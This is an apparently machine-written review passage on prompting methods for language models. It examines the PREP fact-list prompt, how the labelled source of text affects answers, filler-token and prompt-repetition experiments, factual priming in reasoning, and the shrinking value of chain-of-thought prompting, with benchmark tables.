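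PREP was the best of the seven prompts in five of the twelve combinations of model and question set, and it tied for best in another. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the average over models matters more, since a prompt that wins with one model often does badly with another. They also argue that PREP is a good choice for people who can't test their own model. The argument is reasonable, though an average over three models depends heavily on which models are chosen.

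### Questions left unanswered

Some of PREP's advantage could come from getting the model to commit to an answer. On StrategyQA, Phi-3 gave no definite answer to 21 of the 500 questions with the step-by-step prompt and to 8 with PREP. Its accuracy rose from 59.2% (296 right answers) to 70.8% (354). Both percentages are out of all 500 questions, so unanswered questions evidently counted as wrong.

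Phi-3 left 13 fewer questions unanswered with PREP. If it got all 13 right, they would account for 2.6 points of the 11.6-point gain. If it got half right, as with guessing on yes-or-no questions, they would account for 1.3. Among the questions it answered, Phi-3 was right on 61.8% step by step and 72.0% with PREP, a gap of about 10 points. In the earlier run of 200 questions, the number unanswered fell from 12 to 3, which could explain up to 4.5 points of an 11.5-point gain.

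Yu and colleagues interpret the fall as greater model confidence, but one of their examples suggests that the fact list can make an answer more definite while losing the most relevant fact. The example asks whether cactus fruit is an important menu item for a restaurant inspired by Cuauhtémoc. Reasoning step by step, Phi-3 correctly identified Cuauhtémoc as an Aztec emperor, discussed the restaurant's possible themes and concluded that it depends. For PREP, it wrote seven facts that treated Cuauhtémoc as a place in Mexico City and mostly favoured serving the fruit. The fresh instance then answered yes, which was the keyed answer, without having been told that Cuauhtémoc was an emperor.

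### The magnifying-glass question

Yu and colleagues print Phi-3's full replies to one shared-material question under all seven general conditions. The question is which object is less likely to be partly made of a material found in a magnifying glass, (a) a doorstop or (b) a contact lens. The keyed answer is the contact lens.

When asked only for facts, Phi-3 wrote five statements. It wrote that magnifying glasses are typically plastic or glass and that doorstops are often rubber, metal, wood or stone. It described contact lenses as "usually plastic" in one statement and as hydrogel or silicone in another. The list was identical in the three conditions that collect the facts separately, because they used the same request at temperature 0.

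Taken at face value, the list supports the answer marked wrong. It includes plastic as a material for both contact lenses and magnifying glasses, but no material for doorstops. The answer key is probably based on the frame and handle of a magnifying glass, which can be metal or wood like many doorstops, but the list does not include either part.

With two instances, Phi-3 cited the hydrogel and silicone but ignored the words "usually plastic". It did not discuss what doorstops are made of, and it chose the contact lens. With the list copied into the same conversation, it wrote that contact lenses might be plastic and chose the doorstop. With two messages and no copying, it wrote ten more statements, stressing in several that doorstops need no optical material, but still chose the contact lens. Phi-3 chose the doorstop with each of the other four prompts.

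So the same five facts led to both answers, and the reply that followed the list most closely was the one marked wrong. An example from the earlier version has a similar mismatch. The question was whether a golf ball or a clear vase is less likely to share a material with a mosquito net, and the fresh instance first concluded that it was the golf ball, then answered with the vase. Two examples are too few to show how common this is, but they show that a right answer after a fact list may depend little on the facts.

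### The user or the fresh conversation?

The claim about delivery is based on comparing PREP with the single-conversation conditions. On the shared-material questions with general facts, accuracy was 59.67% with two messages, 64.00% with the list copied and 67.67% with two instances. The user states the facts in both of the last two conditions, so user delivery alone cannot explain the 3.67-point difference between them.

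Those points also don't cleanly measure the effect of a fresh instance, because the position of the question changes too. PREP puts the question after the facts, while the copied condition puts it only in the first message, before both copies of the list. This difference could matter. In their earlier version, Yu and colleagues report that a Phi-3 model with a shorter context (the amount of text it can take in at once) sometimes failed in the two-message condition, responding that it did not know the question.

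Position can change accuracy because, in most language models, the representation of each token can draw only on the tokens before it. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, found that sending the whole prompt twice improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and lowered it in none. The gains were larger when the options came before the question, and padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help. When they asked the models to think step by step, repetition made little difference, with 5 gains, 1 loss and 22 ties. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) tested five models on reading comprehension and found no significant gain from repeating only the question. Since PREP's answering instance usually reasons a little before it answers, the position of the question probably explains at most a small part of the 3.67 points.

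The first message may also interfere with the answer. In the general-facts conditions, it tells the model not to answer and to write only the list, and this instruction is still in the conversation when the second message asks for an answer. That may be why Phi-3 replied to the second message in the magnifying glass example with another numbered list.

The object-specific conditions avoid both problems. The first message requests only parts and materials, and the question follows the facts in all three conditions that use a separate request.

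| Object-specific condition | Phi-3 | Aya 23 | Command-R | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 65 | 58 | 64 | 62.33 |
| Two messages | 60 | 60 | 62 | 60.67 |
| List copied | 61 | 68 | 60 | 63.00 |
| Two instances | 62 | 71 | 74 | 69.00 |

Having the user repeat the list raised average accuracy by 2.33 points, and moving to a fresh instance added another 6.00. Command-R accounted for 14 of the 18 additional right answers from the fresh instance, and Phi-3 accounted for one.

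Yu and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the copied condition to repeated information, but their scores do not support this well. Copying the list gave slightly higher average accuracy than using two messages in four of the five comparisons across the question sets and types of request, and lowered it by less than a tenth of a point in the other. Using a fresh instance usually raised accuracy more than copying did.

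However, using a fresh instance changes the apparent source of the list as well as the amount of text. In the copied condition, the context shows that the model wrote the user's "facts" itself, but a fresh instance's context does not, so part of the 6 points could still come from this difference. Separating the two effects would require giving the same list to several fresh instances and changing only a label that names its source.

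### What happens when only the source changes

Later researchers varied the label on identical text, using arguments and answers instead of fact lists. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, asked seven models questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. After a correct answer, they showed the model an argument for a wrong option. Sometimes the argument had no stated source, and sometimes it came with a note that the model itself had produced it in an earlier session.

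All seven models abandoned the right answer more often with the note, on average 55.7% of the time compared with 48.7% without it. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rose from 23.4% to 30.4%. The increase was below 1 point for two models and largest for Qwen3.5-4B, at 18.7 points. If models were less swayed by their own text than by other text, the note should have made them abandon the right answer less often. However, the version without the note did not explicitly attribute the argument to the user, and all seven models ran with reasoning switched off.

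Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, report a similar preference on moral dilemmas. A view generally influenced models more when the prompt described it as their own earlier judgment. This is weaker evidence about fact lists because moral dilemmas have no right answer and another of the paper's effects did not carry over to factual questions.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city and then to make a final choice, usually after seeing advice. The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden. When the prompt attributed the first answer to another model, showing it made almost no difference (33.2% against 31.3%).

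One of their results fits the original idea behind PREP better. When advice supposedly from another model contradicted Gemma's answer, and that answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as probability theory would justify. Advice that agreed with Gemma's answer moved its confidence by about the right amount. A fact list from outside might therefore have extra influence when it contradicts the answer a model would otherwise give.

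The source of a text can affect how a model uses it, even when the source isn't labeled. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) found that when a generated passage and a retrieved one conflicted, models tended to side with the generated passage. This preference was usually stronger when the answering model had written the passage itself, which suggests that models don't generally distrust their own output.

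The closest test of the conversational role itself comes from Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, who placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. One item asks for 1 + 1 and supplies the answer 3. Tsui measured how much less often a model reached the right answer when the error was its own:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

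If a model recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 20% of its own, the blind spot is 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without built-in reasoning. The models corrected the user's mistakes far more readily than their own identical ones, so they seem to check a user's text more than their own, rather than believe it more.

Greater scrutiny could also make it useful to put the list in the user's message, since a model that checks a list is less likely to follow its errors. But Tsui's design changes both who appears to have written the error and where it sits, because an error in the user's message is followed by a new turn, while an error in the model's reply is in text the model is still writing. Adding "Wait" after the model's own error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without changing who appeared to have written the error. For errors that models had made naturally,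 moving them to the user's message led models to catch only 4.3% to 10.8%.

### Why starting again might help

Two studies of longer conversations offer an explanation of PREP's advantage that does not involve trust. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split instructions for coding, database, mathematics and similar tasks into pieces and revealed them one turn at a time. GPT-4o scored 59.1. Its score rose to 76.6 when the user restated every piece in a final message, and to 90.9 when a new conversation began with the same pieces. For GPT-4o mini, the three scores were 50.4, 66.5 and 84.4.

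Yu and colleagues found the same order with object-specific prompts, where copying the information into an existing conversation helped and starting a new one helped more. The gap between the two was much larger in their experiment, probably because the existing conversations contained premature attempts at a solution. In PREP's single-conversation conditions, the earlier reply contains only the facts.

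Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, found that in real conversations models rely too much on their earlier replies and carry errors and stylistic habits from one reply to the next. In one case, a user asked for code using one method and later for code using another. The model wrongly carried over a setting from its old reply, but wrote correct code when that reply was omitted. Across four models, including GPT-5.2, replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often led to a next answer as good as the one produced with the full history, and sometimes a better one.

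Given these findings, PREP's advantage over single-conversation prompts is more likely to come from the fresh conversation than from any special trust in the user. But the findings come from different tasks and mostly newer models, so they are not enough to establish what happened with Command-R on 100 questions about materials.

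## Why written facts help or harm

A fact list can change a model's answer in several ways. The extra tokens add computation, whatever they mean. A fact in the list may make the right answer easier to recall, and a false statement may lead the model to a wrong one. Comparing accuracy with and without a list, as Yu and colleagues did, measures only the net effect.

To separate these effects, researchers replace the facts or reasoning with meaningless text of the same length, called a *filler control*. If filler raises accuracy as much as the facts do, the content of the facts made no difference. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) built a series of such controls. One of their questions is what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Answering it involves no steps to work through, so it isn't obvious why writing anything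 first should help.

### The same weights with reasoning on and off

A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write a chain of thought before it answers. Some reasoning models let users turn the chain of thought off. Gekhman and colleagues used three of these: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Each model has the same weights with the chain of thought on or off, so a difference in accuracy between the two modes cannot come from a difference in stored knowledge.

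The models answered open-ended questions without documents or search. Half of the 2,000 questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected set of short factual questions. The other half came from EntityQuestions and followed four templates, such as "Who is the author of [X]?" and "Who is [X] married to?" The researchers chose these templates because each has many possible answers, so a lucky guess is unlikely.

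They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and measured *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If c of n answers to a question are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. For a question that a model answers correctly 5 times in 100, pass@1 is 5%, pass@10 is about 42% and pass@100 is 100%. The score for a whole benchmark is the average over its questions. At k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy, while at large k it shows how many answers the model can produce at all.

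Pass@k was higher with reasoning on for every model and both question sets. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, it nearly doubled at some values of k. The gap often widened as k grew, but it should have closed if reasoning only made already likely answers more likely. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that reasoning brings out facts that are almost unreachable without it.

More varied guessing could also produce part of this pattern. If a question asks for a year and only 20 years are plausible, 100 random picks among them will include the right one more than 99% of the time. This objection applies less to EntityQuestions, where the gap also appeared.

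Breaking complex questions into steps does not seem to explain the gains. SimpleQA-Verified labels 903 of its 1,000 questions as needing only one step, and the questions labelled as complex did not benefit more than the simple ones. There were few complex questions, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) also argues that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has stored.

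### Replacing the reasoning with "Let me think."

In the controlled experiments, the researchers let Gemini 2.5 Flash write its reasoning, replaced that text with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer with this filler in its context. Accuracy on a single answer rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% with the filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

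Some of this rise might come from reasoning mode rather than the filler. The model may have had more training with reasoning on and do better in that mode regardless of what it writes. The researchers checked this by keeping reasoning on but including "Let me think." only once. The repeated version did consistently better, so the length of the filler mattered too.

The Pennington question shows the same pattern. The model answered 2019 with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it restated the question, planned a web search it could not carry out, and gave the correct year, 2018. It also answered 2018 after the long filler, but not after a single "Let me think."

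Switching Gemini 2.5 Flash to reasoning mode with filler must have produced at least three fifths of the single-answer gain from reasoning on SimpleQA-Verified and at least three quarters on EntityQuestions. With its own reasoning, the model scored 27.9% on 975 of the SimpleQA-Verified questions and 56.9% on 961 of the EntityQuestions ones. The minimum shares hold whatever it scored on the few remaining questions.

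Gekhman and colleagues emphasise that filler never fully matches real reasoning, but their summary measure gives most weight to large k. It takes the relative gain in pass@k over reasoning off and averages it over k from 1 to 100, with k as the weight:

Ω = Σ [k × (pass@k on − pass@k off) / pass@k off] / Σ k

Ordinary accuracy makes up 1/5,050 of the total weight, while values of k from 71 up make up more than half. Real reasoning therefore has a clearer advantage over filler when the model gets many attempts than when it gets one.

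On SimpleQA-Verified, Ω tended to rise with more filler until the input reached 2,048 tokens, then fell steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens.

### What a model can compute over filler

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. Each token can draw on those before it, so filler after a question allows more computation in parallel but does not add layers. A written chain of thought can also add successive steps, because each word the model writes is fed back in at the first layer. Filler cannot carry results forward in this way because its wording is fixed in advance.

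In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small transformer on a task suited to parallel computation: deciding whether any three items in a list added up to zero, counting only the last digit of each sum. Each filler dot could hold the sum of one pair, and a later layer could check for a third item that cancelled it. The model solved the task perfectly with dots but failed without them. It learned to use the dots only when its training also included solutions that spelled out the sums of pairs. Solutions in which each step depended on the previous one were not enough.

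In most tests, filler did not help commercial models released before 2024. Pfau and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 scored the same with filler as when answering immediately on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks. GPT-4 did gain about 10 points, but only on one of four mathematics tasks.

Many newer models do answer more accurately when the prompt includes filler or repeats the problem. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) gave models 907 fairly easy competition problems and required an immediate numerical answer. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.2% without filler and 51.0% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the problem. Dots and Latin dummy text worked about as well as counting. Stating the problem five times instead of once raised the score to 51.2%.

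The gain came from the filler itself, not from the prompt encouraging the model to try harder by mentioning extra space to think. When the prompt announced filler but contained none, Opus 4.5 scored 45.8%, close to its original score. Calling the filler numbers distractors made no difference, and the model scored 51.1%.

The effect varies greatly between models. The table shows Greenblatt's results on generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations, in per cent correct.

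| Model | Problem once, no filler | Counting to 100 | Problem ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8 | 14.3 | 14.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 10.8 |

The differences for GPT-4, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 are small enough to be due to chance, as is GPT-5.2's gain from filler. Gemini 3 Pro lost 21 points with filler and gained 15 with repetition, so testing it with only one of the two would be misleading. Repetition also lets the model read each part of the second copy after seeing the whole problem, which filler does not.

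Filler can help with facts as well as arithmetic. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, asked DeepSeek-V3 questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Filler raised its accuracy from 54% to about 72%. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, used questions that chain known facts, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Brauer and colleagues note that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on chains of three facts from 18% to 34%.

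Brauer and colleagues also examined the models' internal states on questions that add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. They converted the state at each filler token into the number it most resembled. The first fact tended to appear early in the filler and the second later, with the sum just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both facts often appeared without the sum.

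To test whether the model used this information, researchers copied the internal states at the filler tokens from one question into a second question, which added the same number to a different fact. With 100 dots, the model then gave the first question's answer 13% of the time, and in many other cases that answer became much more likely. Filler placed before the question gave no benefit, which fits the explanation, since the model's computation at a token cannot use text that comes later.

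Extra computation may not account for every gain from filler. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, point out that filler also changes the positions of later tokens and what they attend to. In one multiplication test, filler helped even when the researchers prevented it from drawing on any earlier text, so the filler tokens could not have been working on the problem.

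Filler can also disrupt the form of an answer. Lists of animals, fruits or colours cut Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication from about 90% to nearly zero, as the model wrote at length instead of giving short answers. A fall in accuracy with filler, such as Gemini 3 Pro's, therefore does not necessarily mean the model computed less well.

### Facts against filler of the same length

Gekhman and colleagues noticed that Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning about simple questions rarely contained logical steps. The model mostly listed possible answers, described searches and recalled related facts. They proposed that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve. They called this *factual priming*, after the psychological theory that thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to recall.

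They tested the idea by using Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract the facts from each piece of reasoning. They removed facts that only restated the question, and then any statement that gave away the answer. They did this last step twice, once for the correct answer and once for the model's answer, because a list that revealed either would have made the test too easy.

The model then answered again with only the list. In one version, the list replaced its reasoning. In the other, reasoning was off and the list followed the question as additional context. Each version had a filler control of similar length. The filler was again "Let me think." when reasoning was on, and "There is no factual information in the context." when it was off.

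Facts led to considerably higher pass@k than filler on both question sets, with reasoning on or off. Each list and its filler were about the same length, so extra computation cannot explain the difference. The lists worked better with reasoning on, and on EntityQuestions they matched the model's full reasoning with far fewer tokens.

The filler used with reasoning off contains the message that the model has no facts to work with, which could make it a weaker control than neutral text. But accuracy is also higher with facts than with "Let me think.", which contains no such message.

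A more serious concern is that a list could still contain the answer. The filter removed only statements that linked the answer to the question, so a correct name could remain in some other fact. With a stricter filter that removed every fact mentioning the answer, the lists helped less but still did considerably better than filler. Mentions of the answer therefore probably account for some, but not all, of the original benefit.

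These lists also differ from the ones Yu and colleagues collected. In their experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the facts while trying to answer the question, and the researchers picked them out afterwards. A model asked to list facts without answering may choose less useful ones. The experiment is good evidence that a model's own facts can help it recall an answer, but it does not show that every way of asking for facts will produce the right ones.

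### The tenth king of Nepal

One question asks for the tenth king of Nepal, and the correct answer is Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "Jitari Malla" with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it listed all ten kings and answered correctly.

The researchers removed the statement naming the tenth king and gave the remaining facts to the model with reasoning off. The model again answered correctly. When given filler of the same length instead, it named Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah, the seventh king, so the extra tokens alone were not enough in this case. *Thinking to recall*, Gekhman and Herzig's (2026) summary of the work, compares listing the first nine kings to a warm-up that makes the tenth easier to recall.

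The list may also have helped in a simpler way. A model that knows the kings but loses count could name the seventh when asked for the tenth. Once it has written out the first nine in order, it only has to continue the sequence. This is more like working through a problem than recalling one fact from another, and a question about who wrote a book has no such sequence to continue. The example clearly shows facts helping where filler could not, but the way they helped here may not be typical.

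### When the facts are wrong

Related facts can help only if the model recalls them correctly. To see how often factual mistakes accompanied wrong answers, Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in the reasoning behind all 100 answers to each question. Gemini 2.5 Flash, this time with web search, judged each fact separately. The researchers called a piece of reasoning *clean* if every fact was correct and *hallucinated* if at least one was wrong. They left out reasoning that contained no facts or had facts the checker could not settle.

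| | Correct answers after clean reasoning | Correct answers after hallucinated reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

The labels are probably good but not perfect. The researchers checked 20 of them by hand and found no errors, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%. The checker also had instructions to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no supporting evidence. A true but obscure fact could therefore count as a hallucination, and questions about obscure subjects are likely to be harder anyway.

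Question difficulty is the main problem with the totals in the table. A model that knows little about a subject tends to get both the surrounding facts and the answer wrong, even if neither mistake causes the other. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared clean and hallucinated reasoning about the same question. They used questions with at least 10 examples of each kind of reasoning and excluded those that the model always or never answered correctly in both groups.

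Each question's success rate after hallucinated reasoning was plotted against its success rate after clean reasoning. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. The slope would be 1 if wrong facts had no effect and the success rates were measured without error.

However, the success rates are estimates from limited samples, and random error in the clean rates flattens the line even if wrong facts do no harm. If the true rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100% and each question had exactly 10 clean examples, the expected slope with no effect would be 0.83. With 50 clean examples per question, it would be 0.96. Many questions probably had well over 10, so random error is unlikely to explain the whole result, but it makes the slope a poor measure of the effect's size. The average difference within each question would be more informative.

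Even if a model reliably got the same question wrong more often when it wrote a wrong fact, that would not prove that the wrong fact caused the wrong answer. For example, a model that confuses two authors with the same name may give the wrong birthplace and then the wrong book, and correcting the birthplace might not change the answer. A direct test would change only one fact in the reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

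### Choosing reasoning with correct facts

The researchers used the same checks to estimate how much a model would gain by answering only after good reasoning. For each question, they calculated the chance of a correct answer among all 100 samples, among those whose reasoning contained facts, and among those whose facts were all correct. They dropped questions for which any of these groups was empty.

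| Samples used | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Reasoning contains facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Reasoning contains only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

The full gains are 3.4 and 2.9 percentage points, which Gekhman and colleagues give as relative improvements of 12.2% and 5.1%. At least half of each gain came from choosing reasoning that contained any facts, without checking whether they were true.

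The table also roughly shows how much question difficulty affected the audit. Clean reasoning led to a correct answer 41.4% of the time on SimpleQA-Verified when the researchers pooled all the samples, but 31.3% when every question counted equally. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 59.8%. Easier questions produce more clean reasoning, so they count for more in the pooled results. Wrong facts probably do some harm, but much less than the audit's gaps of 15 and 39 points suggest.

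The selection method relies on web search to check the facts, so it is not a practical way to test what a model can recall on its own. Someone with web search could look up the answer. Gekhman and colleagues suggest using the checks in training instead, to reward models for reasoning with correct facts.

### Direct tests on multiple-choice questions

These experiments used open-ended or mathematical questions, where a random guess is rarely right. Pass@k is much less useful for multiple choice, because ten random guesses among four options include the right one about 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰). Ordinary accuracy still works, but the gains may differ because the options already include the right answer.

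Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, tested filler on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options. They placed the filler just before the word "Answer:" and compared the probabilities of the option letters. The table shows percentage accuracy with blank spaces as filler.

| Model | MMLU, none | MMLU, 64 spaces | MMLU, 8,192 spaces | ARC, none | ARC, 64 spaces |
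|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 40.6 | 43.9 | – | 42.7 | 53.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 60.0 | 57.0 | – | 74.9 | 73.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0 | 67.0 | 25.7 | 78.6 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.7 | 78.2 | 25.1 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.5 | 82.7 | 17.2 | 95.2 | 95.1 |

The smallest model gained 10 points on ARC, while the two largest barely changed. Very long filler lowered accuracy to about chance or below. The largest gain across all six kinds of filler was 12.4 points, but it is the best result from many combinations of model, character and length, so it probably overstates the gain a tester would find with new questions.

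Jang and colleagues suggest that small models benefit most because the filler makes up for their limited capacity. But in Greenblatt's mathematics tests, the weakest models gained little or nothing, and more capable models showed the clearest gains. The two results may reflect different effects. On multiple-choice questions, filler might change which letters a small model prefers without improving its recall, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish this from better recall.

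Leviathan and colleagues compared repeating the prompt with adding full stops on benchmarks including ARC, OpenBookQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their results suggest that repeating the question and options helps models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than adding meaningless text does.

The position of the fact list also limits how much of the gain on multiple-choice tests extra computation can explain. In PREP, Yu and colleagues put the list before the question, and filler in that position had no effect in tests by Brauer and colleagues. If the list helps, it is more likely to do so through its content or by leading the model to write a longer explanation before it answers.

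## Step-by-step prompts and the arrival of reasoning models

Asking a model to think step by step has it work towards the answer, whereas asking it for facts leaves the answer for later. The two overlap in practice, because a chain of thought often contains facts and a fact list can reveal the answer. The difference matters most when a question requires an intermediate result. To find the total price of three discounted shirts, a model can write down the price of one and then multiply it by three. A list of facts about discounts would not include that arithmetic.

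In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) asked for step-by-step reasoning with a single sentence and no solved examples. They called the model twice for each question. The first prompt ended with "Let's think step by step", and the model wrote its reasoning. The second contained the question, that reasoning and an opening for the answer, such as "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is". A program then took the first capital letter in the reply as the answer. The main model was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

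Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, but fell from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA. With the plainer opening "The answer is" for both prompts, the drop on CommonsenseQA was larger, from 72.6% to 64.0%.

Results on StrategyQA show how much such a comparison can depend on the baseline. Accuracy rose from 12.7% to 54.8%, an apparent gain of 42 points, with an opening written for yes-or-no questions, but fell from 54.3% to 52.3% with "The answer is". A model that guesses should be right about half the time, so the 12.7% probably reflects replies that the program could not read as yes or no.

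Kojima and colleagues found that the reasoning on CommonsenseQA was often sensible even when the answer was wrong. One question asks where a well-used toy car is likely to be. The model reasoned that the car would be in a child's room, which is in a house, and chose "house". The keyed answer is "child's room", which the model had chosen when it answered without the reasoning. On another question, about what is necessary for getting in shape, the model named three options, B, C and D. The first-letter rule counts that reply as B, which happens to be the keyed answer.

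These examples suggest why reasoning helped so little here. The wrong options in CommonsenseQA are so closely related to the subject that a model can build a reasonable case for several of them. The answer marked correct is often the most typical association, and a longer argument can lead the model away from it.

### Where step-by-step prompts helped

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, looked for this pattern across the field. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with a direct answer on the same model and dataset, giving 1,218 comparisons. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.1% with direct answers and 56.8% with a chain of thought.

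They also ran their own tests on 20 datasets with 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, when prompts included no solved examples. "Soft reasoning" covers questions in everyday language that require more than a simple inference, such as short murder mysteries.

| Kind of question | Direct | Step by step | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
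| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | +0.9 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 | +2.0 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | +4.2 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 | +10.9 |
| Mathematical | 22.6 | 50.2 | +27.6 |

Step-by-step prompting had a worse effect on CommonsenseQA than on commonsense benchmarks on average. Across the 14 models, average accuracy fell from 79.2% with the direct prompt to 77.9% with the step-by-step prompt. Nine models lost accuracy, four gained and one stayed the same. The largest gain was 1.6 points, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 6.4 points.

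Much of the gain on knowledge questions comes from calculation, so it is less of an exception than it looks. MMLU includes mathematics and physics, and up to 95% of the MMLU gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's reply. A tester can't use the equals sign to choose a prompt in advance, since it may appear only in the reply. StrategyQA is a better exception, because ten of the 14 models gained on it consistently. This makes sense, since its questions require several steps that they don't spell out.

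Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution to find out which part of the reasoning helped. They had models translate mathematical and logical problems into a formal plan, such as a short Python program. On many datasets, answering directly from the plan produced only a small part of the usual gain from chain of thought. Working through the plan step by step produced much more, and running it with an outside program usually did better still. Chain of thought therefore seems to help mainly by letting the model track steps as it carries them out, and most commonsense questions have few steps to track.

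Even the small gains outside mathematics and logic may overstate how much step-by-step prompting helps, because a chain of thought uses more computation than a direct answer. Sprague and colleagues point out that a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of computation, for example by combining answers from several direct prompts.

### When the model reasons without being asked

By 2025, many models wrote out some reasoning by default. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) measured how much asking for reasoning still helped on GPQA Diamond. They asked each of the 198 questions 25 times per condition. One prompt told the model to answer without any explanation or thinking, and another told it to think step by step. The table shows the percentage-point change from the first of these prompts to the second. Its last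 column counts only questions that a model answered correctly all 25 times.

| Model | Average accuracy | Right in all 25 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +13.5 | significant fall |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11.7 | +10.1 |
| GPT-4o | between +4.4 and +11.7 | no significant change |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | between +4.4 and +11.7 | −17.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | +4.4 (not significant) | significant fall |
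| o3-mini (reasoning) | +2.9 | no significant change |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | +3.1 | no significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning) | −3.3 | −13.1 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro became more accurate on average, but the number of questions it answered correctly every time fell by 34. Both can happen because a single wrong answer removes a question from that count. Suppose a model always gets a question right when it answers directly, and gets it right 97% of the time when it reasons. Its chance of 25 correct answers in a row drops from 100% to 47%, while its average on that question falls by only 3 points. Large improvements on hard questions can outweigh many such small losses in the overall average.

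The averages for ordinary models compare step-by-step prompting with a direct prompt that forbade explanation. Meincke and colleagues also tested a third condition with no instruction about how to answer. Models often reasoned briefly in this condition, and for those that did, asking for step-by-step thinking had little effect. Part of the gain in the table therefore arises because the direct prompt lowered scores.

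The reasoning models' built-in reasoning stayed on under both prompts. The results therefore show that also asking for step-by-step reasoning adds little and takes 20% to 80% more time, but they do not measure what the built-in reasoning contributes. Vals AI lists several models with their built-in reasoning on and off, and its prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning in both cases.

| Model, GPQA Diamond | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Tokens per question, off | Tokens per question, on |
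|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.55% | 85.86% | 1,960 | 10,490 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.44% | 75.00% | 1,870 | 8,770 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.26% | 80.30% | 2,490 | 9,400 |
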